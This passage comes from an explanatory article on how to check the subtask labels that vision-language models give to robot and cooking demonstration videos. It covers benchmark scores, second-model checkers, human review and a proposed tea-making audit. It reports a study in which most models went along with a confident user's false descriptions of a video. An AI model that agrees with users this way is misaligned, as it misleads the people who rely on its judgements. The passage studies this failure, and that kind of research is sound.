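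The answer without an example scores 0.74 and 0.51. It leaves out the grasp, which the robot needs to perform, but the grasp lasts only two time steps and so has about 3% of the weight. Salfity and colleagues acknowledge that a short subtask can matter more than a long one, and suggest that users raise its weight by hand.

### What a single example changed

These are GPT-4V's average scores on all four tasks, again from the numerical data alone:

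| Task | Time, no example | Time, with example | Meaning, no example | Meaning, with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Lift a cube | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Move a can | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Stack two cubes | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

On cube stacking, the example raised semantic similarity from 0.32 to 0.90, but temporal similarity only from 0.71 to 0.74. GPT-4V's descriptions came much closer to the program's, but it was hardly any better at finding where the stages change. It probably copied names such as "Vertically pick up Cube A" from the example, since its answer in the earlier table repeats them word for word. Salfity and colleagues also suspect that the example led the models to use its terminology.

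Part of the gain comes from correcting timing errors rather than from wording. Without the example, GPT-4V's descriptions in the earlier table run about one stage late, so the arm is described as "descending" while it lifts the cube. The example corrected these mistakes but also supplied the program's phrases, and the score can't separate the two effects. Scoring a correct list written in different words would show how much wording alone lowers the score.

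The door task is a more extreme case. Giving Video-LLaVA, a small open model, an example raised its time score from 0.08 to 0.91 and its semantic similarity from 0.49 to 0.98. Its time score without the example was well below the 0.33 that random lists averaged. The program goes through the same five stages every time it opens the door, so a model could do well by repeating the example with minor changes to the times.

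Random lists are therefore a weak baseline, especially since the paper's lists include subtasks such as "Serve a meal" and "Turn on a light". A better baseline would return the example unchanged for every run. In the paper's cube-stacking example, this baseline's first two subtasks would overlap with those in the table by 77% and 60%, though the grasp subtask would not overlap at all. The abstract reports scores above 90% on both measures, but in the full results only Gemini Pro and Video-LLaVA score that high on both, and only on the door task.

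Salfity and colleagues argue that their evaluation is valid even though other decompositions could be correct, because developers want labels that resemble their own. That defence is reasonable for a developer who needs consistent training data. But since the program never changes its list of stages, a labeller that always returned the usual plan would get every name right. High scores on these runs therefore do not show how the same model would label a demonstration by a person who departs from the plan.

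### A missing rinse can cost less than a finer cut

The tea-maker who rinses shows how the two scores treat such a person. In this invented four-minute recording, the reference has five subtasks and the labeller's generic plan has three:

| Seconds | Reference | Labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Pour water on the leaves | Fill the pot |
| 20–40 | Rinse the cups with the first infusion | Fill the pot |
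| 40–60 | Refill the pot | Fill the pot |
| 60–210 | Brew the tea | Brew the tea |
| 210–240 | Serve the tea | Serve the tea |

Each of the first three reference subtasks covers a third of the labeller's opening subtask, and the other two match exactly. The temporal similarity is

$$\tau_k = \frac{60 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 180 \times 1}{240} \approx 0.83.$$

Even if the encoder gives "fill the pot" a similarity of only 0.5 to each of the three names it replaces, the semantic similarity is about 0.88. The labeller therefore scores 0.83 and 0.88 even though its answer omits the rinse. By comparison, GPT-4V averaged 0.74 and 0.90 on cube stacking with the example.

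Now suppose another labeller finds the rinse and describes everything correctly, but divides each of the five subtasks into two equal halves. Every half overlaps its reference subtask by 50%, so the temporal similarity is 0.50. More generally, if a labeller cuts one reference subtask of length $L$ into pieces of lengths $l_1, \ldots, l_m$, the temporal similarity over that stretch is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left(\frac{l_j}{L}\right)^2.$$

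Groups differ in how finely they divide demonstrations. Moving an object across a table is one subtask under the rules of Wu and colleagues and four under the prompt in *PerturBot*. If the four segments were equally long, they would score 0.25 against a single reference subtask, lower than the 0.32 average for random lists on cube stacking. The *PerturBot* prompt also specifies descriptions in Chinese, so a comparison with an English reference would depend on how well the encoder matches Chinese text with English text.

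Other scoring rules penalize omissions more heavily. *RoboGaze* (2026) tests how well models find failures in robot videos made by AI video generators, and pairs each predicted event with at most one reference event. Under this rule, "fill the pot" in the tea example could match only one of the three subtasks it covers. With three predictions, five reference subtasks and at most three matches, the F1 score could not exceed $2 \times 3/(3+5) = 0.75$, and the length of the rinse would make no difference.

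*RoboGaze* also measured agreement between two annotators who labelled each clip independently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.74 on whether a clip contained a failure. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If half the clips contained failures, 0.74 would mean that the annotators gave the same answer about 87% of the time. If two models differ by less than two careful people usually do, the difference is weak evidence that either model is better.

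### References from instructions and simulator logs

Newer checks cover a wider range of recordings. Kou, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM, *RoboAnnotatorX*, to answer questions about long robot recordings, including which subtasks occur and when. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers from text, using the instruction that came with each real-robot recording and a log of the subtasks with their times for each simulated one.

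According to the supplement to *RoboAnnotatorX*, some of its long real-robot videos are short BridgeData V2 recordings that software joined in sequence. It joined two recordings only if the last frame of one and the first frame of the next had a visual similarity of at least 0.9. The joins supply boundaries that don't depend on anyone's judgement. The names come from the original instructions, so if an operator nudged a bowl aside while following "put the spoon on the towel", the bowl would not appear in the reference.

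The simulated tasks have an advantage over cube stacking because many have no usual order. In one recording the robot opens a microwave, moves a kettle, turns an oven knob and opens a cabinet. A model can't work out that sequence from general knowledge of kitchens. In the supplement's comparison, one model said of a similar recording that the robot took bread out of an oven and put it on the counter. The reference decomposition for that recording includes three doors and a burner knob but no bread.

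Another answer, about folding a cloth, introduces its list as the steps the robot "likely follows" and gives three folds, but the reference has only two subtasks. Comparing the answers with the reference catches both inventions. It doesn't test the harder case, in which a task is usually done in one order and the demonstrator uses another, and the benchmark has no separate set of such demonstrations.

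A language model grades the answers by comparing them with the reference text, without using the video. *RoboAnnotatorX* scored 63.14% under this grading and 68.79% when people checked the answers against the video. Kou and colleagues attribute the difference to correct answers in unfamiliar wording. GPT-4o scored 33.09% and 36.13% respectively, so wording explains little of the gap between the two models.

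The grading prompt for the text comparison also doesn't specify how close the times must be, so the grader has to decide whether a timing error makes an answer wrong. One published answer about a coffee machine gives all four subtask names exactly as in the reference, but it has the robot closing the lid between 52% and 62% of the way through the video. The reference has this between 57% and 72%, so the two intervals share only 25% of their combined span.

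### References written or reviewed by people

For the benchmark in *YUBI-STAG* (2026), people labeled 970 short actions in 100 robot recordings, ten for each of ten tasks. One test isolates timing by giving the model the correct sequence of actions, so it only has to find when each one happens. In another, the model has to both describe the actions and find when they happen, using a task description and a record of what each gripper touched.

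Comparing a model's results on the two tests would show whether it has more trouble deciding what happened than when, which Salfity and colleagues' scores can't show. A model has this problem if it places the subtasks on a given list accurately but writes a poor list of its own. The test with the given list can't detect a model imposing a plan on the video, because the people who wrote the list already included any unusual step.

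The annotators recorded objects, materials, contacts, actions and states, but none of these categories marks a demonstration as unusual. Ten recordings per task could also miss rare variations. If one in ten demonstrators rinsed the leaves, ten randomly chosen tea-making recordings would have a 35% chance of including no rinse.

*FineVLA* (2026) breaks its reference descriptions into separate facts. Its benchmark has 500 videos from ten robot datasets. The videos average 4.3 steps, and their step descriptions, which people reviewed, contain 11,631 facts in total. A language model compares a labeller's description with these facts and marks matches, partial matches, contradictions, omissions and hallucinations.

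These categories help diagnose a generic plan. A missing rinse would count as an omission, a rinse labelled "serve the tea" as a contradiction, and a "put on the lid" label as a hallucination if nobody put one on. With about five facts per step, leaving out a whole step would visibly change the score, even if the step was short. The problem would still not show in the averages if few of the 500 videos contained an unusual step.

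### Scores that a model can earn without the video

A labeller can agree with a good reference because the reference is easy to predict. *RoboChrono* (2026) measured this on recordings of robots and of people working with bare hands, by asking five open models the same questions with and without the images. Without the images, accuracy at naming the current action fell by 22.1 percentage points, but accuracy at predicting the next action fell by only 0.7 points.

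*RoboChrono* suggests that models can use knowledge of how tasks usually go to predict the next action. The small drop could also mean that the models used the images poorly when they had them. Either way, a next-action score is little evidence that a model followed the recording. The larger drop for current actions is more encouraging, because naming the current action is closer to what a subtask labeller does.

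*World In Your Hands* (2025) found a similar contrast in videos of people handling objects. The model Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision scored 76.84 on predicting subtasks but 51.96 on judging whether a subtask was complete, and the paper describes the completion scores as only slightly above random guessing. A labeller has to judge completion whenever it marks the end of a subtask, so it may list sensible subtasks but misjudge whether the person finished each one.

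Agreement is harder to interpret when a model also produced the reference. *Grounded in Time* (2026) splits recordings with rules based on the robot's movements, then uses Qwen3-VL-32B to name the pieces and adjust the boundaries. People or software agents can verify the results. The benchmark uses them to test robot policies, but scoring a VLM against annotations like these would partly measure whether two VLMs have the same biases.

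*ProcVLM* comes closer to that situation. It turns procedural annotations into a training corpus called ProcVQA, which includes questions about dividing recordings into actions, and reports that training improved the model's results on ProcVQA. Some of that improvement could come from learning the annotations' conventions. If the annotations left out a rinsing step, a model that also left it out would be marked correct.

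### Progress as the reference

InternRobotics' *VLAC-Cut* divides recordings by whether the task is moving forwards or backwards, but doesn't name subtasks. It takes the video, the instruction and an optional step-by-step plan, and processes two frames per second by default. *HELP* (2026), its accompanying paper, uses the model to sort robots' own attempts into segments that make progress, stall, lead to failure or recover from it, and keeps the useful segments for training.

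This method allows for setbacks, unlike a program that always runs the same stages, but someone still has to decide what counts as progress. For example, pouring away the first infusion to rinse tea leaves empties a pot that the demonstrator has just filled. Under a reference written for ordinary tea-making, the rinse could count as a step backwards and the refill as a recovery. If the reference included the rinse, both would count as progress.

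The model card mentions a Video Progress Benchmark but gives no scores on it and doesn't identify who set the correct progress values. The abstract of *HELP* gives results only for robots' success rates and speed, which depend on much more than whether the segments are right.

### What agreement can rule out

If the reference is independent of the labeller, a high score rules out some serious faults. A model that describes unrelated activities, or puts most boundaries in the wrong place, can't closely match a log from the program that moved the robot. Agreement on tasks whose steps could be done in any order also makes it unlikely that the model ignored the video. A low score is less informative, because correct labels can differ from the reference in wording or level of detail.

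As with plain accuracy, a high average can't rule out imposed labels if the test contains few unusual demonstrations. In the tea example, a model that returns the usual plan for a recording with a rinse loses about 0.17 in temporal similarity. If one person in ten rinses, the average falls by only 0.017. That is much smaller than the run-to-run variation in GPT-4V's temporal scores on cube stacking, which had a standard deviation of 0.12.

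The reference may also follow a standard unrelated to the demonstrator's plan. If it comes from the robot policy's training data, the standard Yan and colleagues chose for RDD, close agreement shows that the labels suit the policy. If onlookers wrote the reference from the video, agreement shows that the labeller interprets the recording as they do. The purpose of the rinse is still uncertain if those onlookers didn't know the custom.

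Agreement would be more informative if researchers scored each set of labels twice, once against the reference for its own recording and once against the reference for another person who received the same instruction. They would need to compare only the names and their order, because people work at different speeds. If the labels for the person who rinsed matched the other person's reference better than the reference for their own recording, the labeller would have followed the usual plan rather than the video. This test wouldn't work on Salfity and colleagues' recordings, because every run of a task has the same list of names. It needs pairs of demonstrations in which people did different things.

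## Checking labels with people, other models and robot performance

Most robot recordings have no reference list of subtasks to check a model's labels against. Groups can instead ask a second model about the labels, have people review a sample, compare the labels with the robot's recorded movements, or train a robot on them and measure how often it succeeds. Any of these checks might catch a model that describes the wrong activity altogether. An imposed label is harder to catch because a reviewer would also expect it at that point in the task.

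### A second model as the checker

Rishi and colleagues used a second VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to check the labels that InternVL had given 14,470 clips from the biryani videos. They gave Gemini frames from each clip and asked whether the labelled action was visible. Gemini accepted 78.05% of the labels.

Both prompts are lenient. InternVL could list anything "visible or implied" in the frames. Gemini had to answer yes if any part of the action was visible. The prompt's example is a label that mentions turmeric and milk when only the turmeric is visible. That label would pass even if InternVL had mentioned the milk only because cooks usually add it.

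A yes-or-no question about an existing label also can't reveal a missing one. If a labeller leaves out the rinse in a tea video, the checker never gets a question about rinsing. If the labeller calls the rinse "pour tea into the cups", the right answer is yes, even though the label doesn't mention rinsing. The check is better at catching steps that never happened and steps in the wrong order, because in both cases the label doesn't match its clip.

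The rejection rate isn't the same as the share of wrong labels, either. Let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong labels that the checker rejects, and $f$ the share of correct labels that it rejects by mistake. The overall rejection rate $R$ is then

$$R = e\,d + (1-e)\,f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{R - f}{d - f}.$$

For the biryani labels, $R$ is 0.2195. The table shows what this would imply for different values of $d$ if the checker never rejected a correct label:

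| Wrong labels that the checker rejects | Wrong labels before the check | Wrong labels among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | 0% |
| 79% | 28% | 7% |
| 50% | 44% | 28% |
| 30% | 73% | 66% |

The 78% acceptance rate could therefore come from a clean set of labels or a very poor one. The estimate also depends on how often the checker rejects correct labels. If it rejected half of the wrong labels and a tenth of the correct ones, about 30% of the labels would have been wrong before checking.

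A group can measure $d$ and $f$ by having the checker judge labels that people know to be right or wrong. The wrong labels need to be plausible, because a checker that rejects "fry the onions" for a clip of someone washing rice may still accept "serve the tea" for a clip of a rinse.

### Why two models can make the same mistake

Checking labels with a second model is most useful when the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the first model has mislabelled ten rinses as "serve the tea". If the second model made the same mistake on 20% of rinses, independently of the first, it would accept about two of the ten labels. But the first model got these ten wrong, so their frames are probably harder than average to label. A second model trained on similar videos and given the same frames might accept eight or nine.

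If the labeling model and the model checking it have the same expectations and the same evidence, and both choose the likelier description, they always agree, however often they are wrong. Using a checker from another company may not help much if both companies trained on similar cooking videos. Giving the checker different evidence should help more, such as the next 30 seconds of video, in which the demonstrator empties the cups into a tray.

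Real models don't all make the same mistakes. Gemini rejected more than a fifth of InternVL's labels despite the lenient prompt, and some of those labels probably described objects or actions that weren't in the video.

The overlap is likely to be larger when a model judges its own work. For PDRVLA, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B to write most of the subtask labels, then to assess in selected frames whether the current subtask was complete. Qwen first summarized earlier events, then made its assessment from that summary and the current frame. If Qwen describes the rinse as a serving in the summary, the assessment starts from that mistake. Wang and colleagues used these assessments as training data and don't describe using them to correct the subtask labels.

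### Agreeing with a confident user

Sethuraman and colleagues measured how often models reject plausible but false descriptions of a video. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write pairs of statements about 186 Ego4D videos, one true and one with a small change. The model under test then received the video and the false statement, from a user who claimed to have "carefully studied" the video, and had to agree or disagree. Five people did the same task on a sample of 400. The table gives the percentage of false claims that people and some of the 11 models rejected:

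| | Overall | Order swapped | Action reversed | Similar action substituted | Object changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.6 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 48.1 | 43.9 | 49.1 | 47.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.0 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.6 | 38.4 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.9 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 28.4 | 29.2 |

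All ten models other than Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected fewer than half of the claims, which is worse than chance. Gemini came close to the human score on substituted actions, such as "mincing" for "slicing", mainly because people found these hard too. It was 15 points behind the human score on swapped order.

We can't use these figures directly as $d$ in the biryani check, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wasn't among the models tested, and Rishi and colleagues asked it a neutral question, without an expert who had already given an answer. Prompt wording can matter a great deal. In a related experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Sethuraman and colleagues varied how strongly the prompt pushed towards an answer. The share of the model's attention on the video, measured as it began its reply, fell from 24.6% with a neutral prompt to 11.8% with the most assertive one. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences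 an answer, but the drop suggests that a checker asked a neutral question would do better than the table implies.

The test also has no matching set of true statements, as Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge. A model that agreed with 70% of statements regardless of whether they were true would reject 30% of the false ones, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It would also reject 30% of the true ones, so $d$ and $f$ would be equal and its verdicts would carry no information about the labels. A model that rejected 30% of false statements and no true ones would be a weak but usable checker.

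An imposed label could be harder to reject than these false statements because it describes what usually happens, while the statements only had to be plausible. Closeness to the truth also seems to matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9% of the false statements it wrote itself and 83.4% of those written by the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose changes were sometimes cruder. This is some evidence that a model can recognise its own false statements, but Gemini had written these to be false. A labeller that calls a rinse "serve the tea" has already given its best answer, and asking it again adds no new information.

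### What human reviewers can catch

Human audits differ in what reviewers can correct. Wei and colleagues' reviewers judged each decomposition as a whole, so a missing step, such as a rinse, should have counted as a failure. The five people who checked CycleVLA's labels could move the boundaries but not change the list of steps. Reviewers in the biryani study judged only differences that a model had proposed. Rishi and colleagues say that looking for every difference between the videos would have been impractical. That limit is reasonable, but it means the reviewers could not find differences the model had missed.

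A small sample can also miss rare steps. If reviewers found no errors in 100 recordings, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. In a corpus the size of PDRVLA's, which has 1.88 million labelled episodes, that would be about 56,000.

Reviewers can use their time better by deliberately checking some unusual recordings. They could start with those that are much longer than others of the same task, contain an extra opening and closing of the gripper, or don't match the usual sequence of actions, as in AXG-Reasoner. The error rate among these recordings wouldn't apply to the whole corpus, so reviewers would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

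### Correcting a draft or starting from nothing

Editing a model's draft is faster than labelling a video from scratch, but it can lead to anchoring, where the first answer a person sees pulls their own answer towards it. For example, someone who watches the tea video with "serve the tea" already on the screen may see the action as serving, when they might otherwise have wondered why the tea ended up in the tray.

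Sethuraman and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They had the same five people judge false statements in two ways. When asked neutrally whether a statement described something that didn't happen, all five said yes for 96% of the statements. When a supposed expert asserted the statements and asked for agreement, people rejected 89.6%. The researchers conclude that the confident framing swayed some answers.

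However, this effect did not appear for the statements that Qwen wrote, where the two figures were 93% and 94.5%. The measures also differ, since the neutral figure counts only unanimous answers. And a draft label on a screen is less forceful than an expert's assertion, so any effect on people who edit labels could be smaller.

A team could measure anchoring directly by splitting its reviewers at random. Half would edit the model's draft and half would label the same recordings without it. If 80% of the reviewers without the draft recorded the rinse, but only 50% of those editing a draft that omitted it did, the draft would have lowered the share by 30 percentage points. The comparison needs recordings that contain unusual steps. On ordinary recordings, the two groups could agree closely because the draft was right.

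Some errors would remain either way. Sethuraman and colleagues found that people sometimes treated near-synonyms as equivalent and made more mistakes towards the end of a long session. A tired reviewer who accepts "mincing" for "dicing" will probably also accept "pour tea into the cups" for a rinse, especially since the label describes the movement correctly.

### Reviewers have scripts too

One objection to human audits is that what people know about how tasks usually go can also mislead them. The students in Bower and colleagues' experiments remembered actions that their texts did not mention. An annotator who has never seen gongfu tea made has no name for the rinse and may label it as the most similar step they know.

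Adding annotators doesn't solve this if they share expectations. Sethuraman and colleagues' annotators, all students of computing or electrical engineering, agreed almost perfectly on which statements were false, with a kappa of 0.91. Such agreement is good evidence that the labels are correct when the question is, for example, whether a table is wooden or glass. But if five people who had never seen gongfu tea all mislabelled the rinse as "serve the tea", their agreement would be just as high.

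People still have advantages over a VLM that receives one frame per second. They can watch the whole video at full speed, replay the moment when the cups are emptied, and say that they don't know what a step is for. A review form should let them mark a step as unclear. If several reviewers do, the group can ask someone who knows the custom.

In *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models* (2024), Blank, Reuss and colleagues made a different criticism of human labels, arguing that those from crowd workers were low in quality and variety. They built a system called NILS to label long robot recordings without human help. It detected the objects in a scene and used changes in those objects to divide and name the tasks. This ties a label such as "open the drawer" to a change in the drawer. It would help less with the rinse, because tea also runs into the cups during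 serving.

### Movement can refute a grasp

For some of its training examples, PDRVLA describes the next movement in words using the robot's own measurements instead of a VLM, so the description doesn't depend on what usually happens in a kitchen. Software compares the arm's position and the gripper's opening with the same measurements half a second later. It ignores changes below a threshold and describes the rest in a sentence, for example that the gripper moves forward and tilts down.

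The same measurements can test a label. PDRVLA puts the gripper's opening on a scale from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open). If a segment is labeled "grasp the cup" but the opening stays at 0.9 throughout, the label is wrong. If the gripper closes to 0, it probably missed the cup, because a cup would have stopped the fingers earlier. A thin cloth wouldn't stop them, so the rule has to depend on the object.

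"Warm the cups" has no such test, because the arm tilts the pot the same way to serve the tea. Even a thermometer wouldn't help, because serving hot tea also warms the cups. A scale under the tray could detect liquid poured into it. That would be evidence against "serve the tea", but it wouldn't show why the demonstrator poured the liquid away.

The measurements also have to match the video. Wu and colleagues checked this for LingBot-VLA 2.0 by drawing the robot's recorded positions over the images and having human annotators look for mismatches. That makes the robot data suitable for tests of grasping and moving. The measurements are less reliable for the corpus's first-person videos, where software often has to estimate the hand's position from the images. A video could stay in the corpus with valid hand positions in as few as 20% of its frames, so a brief grasp could occur entirely in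 frames without them.

### Robots can succeed on generic labels

Many groups judge their labels by whether a robot trained on them performs better. Better performance is the result they care about, but it is weak evidence that the labels describe what the demonstrator did. If every rinse and serving in the training data is labeled "pour tea into the cups", the policy can still learn to pour, because training requires phrases that go with consistent movements, and even a generic phrase can.

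The success criterion may also cover only the steps in the generic plan. Wu and colleagues score part of their robot's performance with step-by-step point lists. For taking a bowl out of a microwave, the robot gets 25 points each for opening the door, grasping the bowl, putting it on the table and closing the door. A robot that learned only these steps can get full marks, even if some demonstrators also wiped up a spill, because the list gives no points for wiping.

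A robot policy's success can depend only loosely on the text it writes, as one of PDRVLA's experiments shows. Wang and colleagues trained a policy to describe the scene, the task's progress and the next movement before acting. On LIBERO's long tasks, it succeeded 95.6% of the time when it wrote the descriptions and 96.0% when it skipped them. A policy trained without descriptions succeeded 92.8% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the descriptions rather than writing them during the test. On a harder version of the benchmark, the policy trained on descriptions did slightly worse overall than the one trained without them, whether or not it wrote them during the test.

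A stricter experiment would train two policies on the same recordings, one with each recording's own labels and one with labels from another demonstrator's recording of the same task. If both policies succeeded equally often, the differences between demonstrators' labels would not have affected the result.

### What the largest pipelines report

Neither of the two largest labelling efforts covered here reports how accurate its subtask labels are:

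| | PDRVLA | LingBot-VLA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | 20,101 hours | About 60,000 hours |
| Source of the labels | Qwen3.8-27B, plus labels supplied with some datasets | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Reported checks on the recordings | Software filters for faulty or misaligned data | Software filters, plus people who check video quality and recorded positions |
| Reported accuracy of the subtask labels | None | None |
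| Evidence about the labels' usefulness | Robot success with and without subtask text | No comparison with and without the labels |

Wu and colleagues publish statistics about their labels, including how often each action category except "idle" occurs and how long it lasts on average. These could reveal a large error, such as a corpus with no labels for opening things, but they would hardly change if the labeller left out every rinse.

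Researchers have left this gap despite their interest in data quality. Wang and colleagues sampled 162,081 frames to check whether the heights of robot arms in one benchmark fall within the range in their training data. They also report confidence intervals for how well their model predicts future images. A label audit on a similar scale would take far more work, because software can read heights from a file but a person has to watch each video to check its labels. Still, checking even a few hundred recordings would give a first estimate of label accuracy.

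Wang and colleagues could also do a rough check with little extra work. They kept the subtask labels that came with some of PDRVLA's source datasets, including RoboCOIN and GALAXEA. Running Qwen on those recordings too would show how often its labels agree with the supplied ones. A person would need to judge the disagreements, because the supplied labels may follow different conventions or contain mistakes.

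PDRVLA does not report an error rate for its labels. The 25% pass rate that Wei and colleagues found for Qwen3.8-27B is only a loose guide to their accuracy, partly because a single bad boundary was enough to fail a recording.

### A worked audit

A small audit could test directly whether a pipeline imposes a plan. Suppose a group recruits 20 people who normally rinse their tea leaves and 20 who don't. Everyone gets the same pot, cups and tray and the same instruction, "make tea". Before each step, they say what they are about to do and why. The group removes the audio before the model labels the videos, so that it can't copy what people said.

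The audit starts with a control run in which the group replaces every image with a black frame and keeps the prompt, the instruction and the number of frames the same. If the pipeline plans from the first image, as TREAD does, the group keeps that image. If the model still returns "fill the pot, brew the tea, serve the tea", the group has a record of the plan that the prompt produces without a demonstration. This doesn't prove that the model ignores real videos. In REVEAL, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst model on blank videos and the best on reordered ones. If the model instead reports that it can't see anything, it can recognise missing evidence, but it may still misread an ambiguous pour.

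Next, the group labels all 40 recordings and counts how many decompositions contain a rinse:

| Rinses labelled, people who rinse | Rinses labelled, people who don't | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The labels mostly follow the video |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | The pipeline misses the rinse or gives it another name |
| 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | The equipment or the instruction leads the model to expect a rinse, whether or not it happens |

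In the top row, the difference is 70 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22. Labelling the same recordings many times would reduce the effect of the model's randomness, but only more demonstrators would show whether the result holds for other people.

If the count is zero in both groups, the team can find out why by giving the model more frames from the seconds when the rinse takes place and asking a neutral question about them. If it now describes someone emptying the cups into a tray, the earlier run either lacked the necessary frames or had them but followed the usual plan. The team can tell which by repeating the question with only the original frames. If the model still describes the rinse, more frames are unlikely to be the main fix, and the team should look at the labelling prompt.

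The last part compares the labels with what the demonstrators said. Rishi and colleagues chose biryani videos in which cooks explain their steps, but InternVL labelled the clips without sound. In one summary that combines the images with the narration, the cook adds two heaped tablespoons of salt to the rice water because most of it will be drained off later. A camera can record the salt, but the reason would be hard to infer from that clip alone because the draining happens later.

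For the tea recordings, a comparison might give results like these:

| Label for the first pour | What the demonstrator said | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| "Rinse the leaves and warm the cups" | "I'm rinsing the leaves and warming the cups" | The label matches the stated purpose |
| "Pour tea over the cups" | "I'm rinsing the leaves and warming the cups" | The label is accurate but leaves out the purpose |
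| "Serve the tea" | "I'm rinsing the leaves and warming the cups" | The label is wrong, and imposed if it comes from the usual plan |
| "Rinse the leaves and warm the cups" | "I always throw the first one away, I don't know why" | The label supplies a purpose that the demonstrator didn't state |

The error in the last row is the easiest to miss. The label names a real step in gongfu tea, the video shows every movement in that step, and a reviewer who knows the custom would probably approve the label. But the reason it gives for this demonstrator's movements comes from the custom rather than the video.
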